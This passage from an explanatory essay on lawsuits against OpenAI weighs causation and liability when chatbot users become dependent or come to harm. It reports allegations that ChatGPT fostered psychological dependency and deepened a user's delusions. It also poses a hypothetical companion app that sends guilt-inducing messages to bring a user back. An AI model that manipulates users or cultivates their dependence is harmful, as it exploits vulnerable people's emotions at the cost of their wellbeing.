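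The two sides' arguments in the lawsuits against OpenAI roughly match the design and vulnerability explanations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency. OpenAI replied that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another suit, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's suicide.

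A court has since coordinated a number of such cases in a single California proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment on these cases because they involve "many factors and circumstances" that first filings often omit. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

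The lawsuits are an imperfect guide to problematic dependence because most concern suicide, self-harm or delusions. Plaintiffs usually allege that dependence was a step towards that harm, and a jury could accept that someone depended on a chatbot but still doubt that the dependence led to the harm.

### From cause to responsibility

A plaintiff's earlier troubles do not necessarily excuse the product. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT lacked safeguards and deepened his delusions. His illness came first, but the chatbot's replies could still have harmed him. Under American injury law, a wrongdoer is generally liable for the full harm he causes, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. For example, a careless driver who knocks down an old woman with brittle bones is liable for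 her broken hip, even if a younger woman would only have been bruised.

That rule applies only once someone has shown that the defendant did something wrong. A person can become dependent even on a carefully designed companion. Knox and colleagues compare a product with a more responsibly designed one. If the user would have been equally dependent on the more responsible product, his dependence gives little reason to blame the one he used.

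Responsibility also depends on what a company could have foreseen. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a different kind of case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen emotional reliance, at least in recent cases, because it has published an estimate of how many users are heavily attached and admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations.

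Proving that a design is faulty doesn't prove that the fault caused a particular person's dependence, however. Civil courts generally ask whether the fault more likely than not caused that person's injury. Suppose a feature raises lonely users' risk of dependence from 4% to 6%. Of every 1,000 such users, 60 become dependent, 40 of whom would have done so anyway. The feature has harmed 20 people, but the chance that it made the difference for any one of the 60 is only about one in three, so on those figures alone all 60 could lose in court. If the feature tripled the risk to 12%, the chance would be two in three, and all 120 dependent users could win, including the 40 who would have become dependent anyway.

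Group statistics are therefore a poor way to decide individual cases. They can also understate a feature's effect, for instance if it speeds up a dependence that would otherwise have taken years to develop. A plaintiff needs evidence from her own history. Dana's case would be stronger if her records showed that she had deleted the app, received a notification that her companion missed her, and reinstalled it the same night. If she had also reinstalled it three times without such a message, the company could credibly argue that she would have returned anyway.
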